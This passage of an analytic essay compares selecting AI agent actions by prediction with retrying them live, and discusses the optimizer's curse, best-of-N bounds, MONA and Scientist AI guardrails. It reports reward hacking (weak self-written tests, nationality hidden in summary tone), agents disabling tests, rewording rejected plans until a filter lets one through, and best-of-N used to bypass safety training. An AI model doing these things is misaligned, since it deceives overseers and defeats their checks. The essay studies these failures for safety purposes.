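The essay recommends Smith and Winkler's remedy, which is to combine each estimate with a prior expectation, giving uncertain estimates less weight. In the box example, if one expects about 45 coins with a standard deviation of 5, the estimate of 60 shrinks to about 49, and the box with exactly 50 is chosen. If the prior's standard deviation is 10 instead, the estimate shrinks only to 54, and the wrong box is still chosen. Several commenters worry about where the prior should come from, and the worry seems justified, since the prior's spread changes which box is chosen. When all the forecasts are equally uncertain, the correction doesn't change their ranking and affects only the decision whether to act.

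All of this assumes that errors are random and well behaved. A verifier may instead have blind spots and give a few bad candidates extremely high scores. *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt* (2026) cites a 2023 experiment by Gao and colleagues in which using an imperfect reward model to pick the best of N answers made true performance worse once N passed a certain size. The optimizer's curse alone would not explain this decline.

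### Two replies in defence of prediction

Retrying agents also rely on fallible signals. Suppose a success message appears after 90% of real successes and 20% of failures, and an agent with a 30% chance of success on each attempt retries until it sees the message. It will have actually succeeded 66% of the time, the same rate as if it had selected actions using a verifier with those error rates, but the effects of its failed attempts will remain in the environment. Live signals are usually more accurate than forecasts because they come after the event, but an agent acting live can tamper with them, for instance by disabling the tests its patch has to pass. A proposed action can't tamper with anything before it runs, although its wording can still mislead the verifier.

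A verifier can also filter actions instead of choosing the highest-scoring one, rejecting any whose predicted harm is too high and otherwise accepting whatever the agent proposes. A filter that rejects one candidate in ten mostly passes ordinary candidates, whereas choosing the highest predicted success out of 1,000 favors extreme scores, where errors are concentrated.

This is a good reason to prefer filters, but the benefit depends on what the agent does after a rejection. Suppose the filter misses 5% of harmful actions, and an agent set on one harmful plan keeps submitting reworded versions. If the filter's errors are independent, at least one of 20 versions will get through 64% of the time. The agent is then retrying against the filter instead of the live environment. In practice the errors will be correlated, since a filter that blocks a plan once will tend to block it again, but it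 still seems wise to stop after a few rejections and call a person.

### How strongly each method selects

So far the question has been how much harm each method does. A separate question is how hard each one pushes toward its goal. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Let π(y) be the probability that a single unselected attempt is y, and q(y) the probability that y is the attempt the method ends with. The shift from π to q is

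D(q‖π) = Σ q(y) ln(q(y)/π(y))

measured in *nats*, the unit that goes with natural logarithms. A method that changes nothing has a shift of zero.

Researchers long used the formula ln N − (N − 1)/N to calculate the shift from best-of-N. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proved that this is only an upper limit, whatever score ranks the outputs. In the paper's example, a model gives a good or a bad output with equal probability. The shift never exceeds ln 2, or 0.69 nats, however many outputs one draws, while the formula grows without limit.

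Retrying independently until success makes each successful attempt 1/p times as likely as it would be on a single try, where p is the chance that a single try succeeds. The shift is therefore ln(1/p).

| Method | Shift in nats |
|---|---|
| Best of 2 | at most 0.19 |
| Best of 8 | at most 1.20 |
| Best of 100 | at most 3.62 |
| Retry until success, p = 0.5 | 0.69 |
| Retry until success, p = 0.3 | 1.20 |
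| Retry until success, p = 0.01 | 4.61 |

Neither formula depends on where the failures happened. The agent with a 30% chance of success can make up to five independent live tries, or it can draft five candidates for a perfect verifier to choose from. Either way, its final attempt succeeds 83% of the time and the shift is 0.61 nats. By this measure, selection by prediction optimizes as much as live retry does.

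The measure covers only the final attempt, so it leaves out the effects of earlier attempts, such as a second email. It also assumes that each live attempt starts from the same state. Finally, it measures the size of the shift but not its direction, so a filter against harm and a search for profit can score the same number of nats.

Best-of-N selection offers some reassurance because choosing among N candidates can make any particular output at most N times as likely. This bound follows from the exact probabilities that Beirami and colleagues derive. If an agent proposes a certain dangerous action once in a million drafts, picking the best of eight raises that to at most eight in a million, even if the verifier gives that action the highest score.

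But the shifts add up over a run. If an agent takes 40 turns and chooses among four candidates at each one, the limit is 0.64 nats per turn and about 25 nats for the run. Choosing once among complete runs would require roughly 300 billion of them to reach the same limit. Real shifts are much smaller, especially when the four candidates are nearly identical, but choosing at every turn still allows far more selection than choosing once at the end.

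### Optimization without training

A system can optimize for an outcome even if the model inside it has fixed weights and isn't itself optimizing anything when it answers a question about the future. A chess program, like the one in *Selection vs Control*, optimizes for winning even if its weights never change, because it searches for winning moves.

Bhandari and colleagues describe their method as an approximate form of *policy improvement*, a standard step in reinforcement learning (training by reward) in which an agent switches to actions with higher estimated value. Their selector repeats this step at every turn without updating any weights. Beirami and colleagues report that best-of-N often matches or beats reinforcement learning in how much reward it gains for a given shift in the model's output. Developers have also trained models to imitate best-of-N's choices, which puts the effect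 of the selection into the weights. Other researchers have used best-of-N to bypass models' safety training by drawing many answers and keeping the most harmful.

A system that uses a predictor to pick the best predicted outcome is an outcome optimizer, even if the predictor itself has no goal. Strictly, it optimizes the predicted outcome rather than the real one, and the less accurate the predictions are, the more it selects for the predictor's mistakes. Better predictions reduce accidents, but the system is still an optimizer, and what it optimizes is closer to the real outcome.

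Live retry can find a strategy that nobody foresaw, because the strategy only has to work, whereas selection by prediction picks a strategy only if the predictor rates it highly. This requirement rules out some brilliant solutions along with some dangerous ones, and it improves safety only if the predictor gives low ratings to the dangerous strategies whose effects it can predict.

### Rewarding foresight instead of results

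MONA (Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval) is an attempt to use that difference to train safer agents. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) addresses *multi-step reward hacking*, a kind of cheating in which an agent earns a high reward through several steps that work only in combination. An overseer who looks at each step may not notice it.

Ordinary reinforcement learning trains an agent to choose the action a in state s that maximizes

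r(s, a) + expected later rewards

so an early step can pay off by setting up a later cheat. MONA drops the later rewards and adds an overseer's judgment of how useful the step looks for the future:

r(s, a) + approval(s, a)

The agent can still learn long plans, but only plans whose individual steps seem sensible to the overseer.

In one experiment, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program, which had to pass them. With ordinary training, the model wrote tests that were correct but too easy, and its programs scored well on those tests but badly on a better, hidden set. With MONA, the model scored lower on its own tests but higher on the hidden ones.

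In another experiment, the model summarized a loan application, leaving out the applicant's nationality, and then decided on the loan from the summary alone. The researchers had set up the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer, while the applicant's cash flow did so only 70% of the time. Under ordinary training, the model learned to pass on nationality through its tone, for example by describing the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. The MONA model reached about the best score possible without using nationality.

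Farquhar and colleagues then replaced approval of the summary itself with approval based on the loan decision, which they had a frozen model finish. The model writing the summaries soon went back to hiding nationality in their tone. No real loan was at stake in either version, so using outcomes to decide which summaries to reward brought the cheating back.

That result bears directly on trials in copies and simulated runs. Farquhar and colleagues rank six sources of approval by how much they depend on outcomes. The right-hand column below adds the closest match among ways of choosing an action:

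| Source of approval, from safest to least safe | Closest way of choosing an action |
|---|---|
| Overseer predicts how they would finish the task themselves | A person approves only steps they could build on |
| Overseer predicts how useful the action will be | A verifier scores an action before it runs |
| A more powerful predictor makes that judgment | A stronger model acts as the selector |
| Overseer finishes the task in a simulator or for real | A person tries out the plan in a copy |
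| The agent finishes the task in a simulator | Trial in a copy, or complete runs in a world model |
| The agent finishes the task for real | Live retry |

The comparison between training and selection is only approximate, because training accumulates the effects of many thousands of runs, while a selector starts afresh on each task. But it shows why where failures happen is a separate matter from how strongly outcomes are optimized. Testing actions in a perfect copy of the environment avoids the side effects of failed attempts but leaves nearly all the pressure toward whatever gets results. An imperfect simulator reduces that pressure slightly, since the agent gains nothing from exploiting a weakness in the real environment that the simulator lacks.

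Better prediction is not always safer, as the third row shows. Farquhar and colleagues imagine an overseer who asks a prediction market how well each loan summary will do. The traders might notice the nationality hidden in a summary, correctly predict a high reward and bid the summary up. The overseer would then unknowingly approve the cheat, because the traders are predicting the reward, not judging whether the method is acceptable.

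Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge MONA's limits. It doesn't prevent cheating within a single step, such as writing a program that lists the expected answers to its tests. The agent still has a reason to mislead the overseer about the current step. MONA would also probably never find anything like "Move 37", a move by the Go program AlphaGo that baffled experts but turned out to be brilliant. They don't recommend MONA for current systems, where they think monitoring is enough.

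Richard Ngo questioned the value of short-sighted training in 2020, partly because a model may learn to pursue goals within a task even if training never rewards it for planning ahead. Farquhar and colleagues accept that MONA removes only the incentive to cheat over several steps and cannot guarantee that the model won't cheat this way. Liang and colleagues argued in 2025 for giving overseers more information about outcomes, by simulating the consequences of a model's advice before they rate it. This is meant to reduce flattery, which is cheating in a single step. MONA and simulated feedback address different problems, and a system that has both problems would have to trade one off against the other.

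The experiments are also small. The two with language models had only two steps per task, and in the programming experiment the researchers told the model to be a bad programmer so that training had something to improve. Still, the experiments show that the source of the reward can matter even when the task and the model stay the same.

### A predictor with a veto

*Scientist AI*, by Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, goes further and proposes a powerful AI that only predicts. One proposed use is as a guardrail for an agent. When the agent suggests an action, the predictor estimates the probability that it would violate at least one plausible reading of the safety rules, and the guardrail blocks the action if that probability is above a threshold. For example, a rule against bothering customers might forbid duplicate emails or all unrequested ones, and the guardrail would block a script that was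 likely to break either version.

This is a filter, so it avoids the worst of the optimizer's curse as long as nothing is searching for gaps in it. The paper acknowledges that such a search could arise if users ask the predictor for plans. Sampling the most probable plans could imitate reward maximization, and a goal that is hard to achieve within the safety rules could lead to plans that exploit loopholes in them. The suggested defences include rejecting queries that rest on nearly impossible assumptions and using a stricter threshold when the predictor is unsure of its estimate.

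A successor paper, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), describes the training in more detail. It requires training to be *consequence-invariant*, meaning that developers never reward or select a predictor for what happens after people use its predictions. For example, they may not choose between two saved versions by checking which did better in use. The predictor can still forecast the effects of its own answers, but training does not reward it for bringing them about.

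The guardrail in this version withholds an answer if releasing it, rather than abstaining, would raise the log-odds of harm, ln(h/(1 − h)) for a harm probability h, by more than a set amount. Oddly, this can block a small increase in the probability of harm but allow a larger one when some harm is likely anyway. Going from 0.1% to 0.2% raises the log-odds by 0.69, while going from 10% to 11% raises them by only 0.11. A limit of 0.5 would block the first increase and allow the second, which adds ten times as much to the probability of harm.

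The main theorem puts a limit on the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor:

P(dangerous) ≤ C × R

All possible predictors can be grouped by how well they fit the training data. R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group before training, and C is the most that training can multiply a group's share. The argument for a small R is that a dangerous predictor would have to understate risks in a coordinated way over many questions, and few random predictors would do that. The argument for a small C is that consequence-invariant training gives no signal favoring those few. Both arguments seem reasonable, but they are not measurements, and the paper leaves open a key step, how to convert raw text into statements about who claimed what.

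The theorem also leaves out most of the harm that agents have done so far. It excludes honest mistakes, such as most duplicate emails and wrong deletions, and it excludes agents built on top of the predictor. *AI Safety* (2026), which recommends Scientist AI as one part of a larger safety system, describes such an agent, in which an outer program receives a goal, makes a plan and proposes actions, and the predictor checks them.

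By the successor paper's own reasoning, that outer program may be an optimizer. The paper holds that the sign of intention is reliably reaching an outcome that unaimed behaviour would almost never reach. Finding such a rare outcome takes a signal that shows when the search is getting closer, and the training method keeps that signal from the predictor. But a program that uses the predictor to rate 1,000 plans by their chance of success, and carries out the best, gets that signal from the predictor's honest answers. The whole system then pursues the goal even though the predictor stays disinterested.

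These points don't refute Scientist AI. Its designers want any pursuit of goals to sit in code that people can read and audit. This is an advantage over a goal hidden in a model's weights, because an auditor can see how many plans the program compares and what it ranks them by. The safety of the combined system then depends on the ranking, the number of candidates and the veto, none of which the theorem covers.

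### Cases near the boundary

Zou and colleagues built a small verifier that judges actions before they run. It learned from actions that had already run in copies of the environment, so the failures in its training data affected no live system. When the verifier guides an agent, the rejected candidates never run, so in terms of side effects this is selection by prediction. Its scores still contain a good deal of information about which actions work.

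The researchers also selected for results when they designed it. In a preliminary test, they compared checking the agent at every step, at regular intervals and only as it was finishing. The agent fixed 76.6% of bugs when checked only at the end, at 1.29 times the cost of no checking, and 76.0% when checked at every step, at 2.32 times the cost. This helped persuade the researchers to check selectively. Such a comparison is ordinary good practice on a benchmark. If a company instead compared verifiers by releasing each one to its customers and keeping whichever did best, it would be retrying live with whole versions of its software, and it would also break the rule of consequence-invariance.

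In a staged release, a company might try a new email script on 1,000 of its 100,000 customers before sending to the rest. This is a live attempt with real side effects for those 1,000 people, but for the other 99,000 it works more like a trial in a very faithful copy. If the script sends a duplicate to one customer in 500, the trial will produce about two duplicates, compared with 200 in a full release, and has an 86% chance of producing at least one.

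That leaves a 14% chance that the faulty script looks clean. If the company tries ten scripts that all have this fault, there is a 77% chance that at least one looks clean, so a developer who keeps releasing new versions until nobody complains may settle on a faulty one that passed by chance. Staging limits the harm from each failure, but it doesn't prevent the company from choosing a script based on a noisy result.

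Some tools offer a dry run, which reports what a command would do without doing it, such as listing the files it would delete. The live system makes this forecast from its own current data, which avoids many of a world model's errors. This counts as selection by prediction if the dry run has no side effects. A dry run that contacts a payment company to check a card is already acting on someone else's system. The forecast is also limited to the information available to the tool. A mail service can confirm that an address is valid, but it can't predict whether its reply to the real request will get lost.

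An agent that mistakes a live system for a simulation still causes real side effects. In the misconfigured security tests, models acted as freely as they would in a copy, but their failures affected the live environment. Such a case counts as live retry, however the prompt describes the environment, and is worse than ordinary live retry because the agent has less reason to hold back.

Mistaking a simulation for a live system harms nobody directly, but the agent may avoid risky actions that it would try if it knew it was in a simulation, so the trial can miss useful solutions. Its good behaviour in the trial is also weak evidence of how it would act on a live system that it mistook for a simulation.

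For a pure predictor, a false belief that its answers have no effects can be a safety measure. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues suggest asking Scientist AI what would happen if its answer were deleted unread, so that it has no self-fulfilling prophecies to choose among. They warn that if this assumption contradicts what the predictor has learned, almost any probability could pass as valid. An agent should not be given this belief, because its actions have effects whether or not it believes they do.
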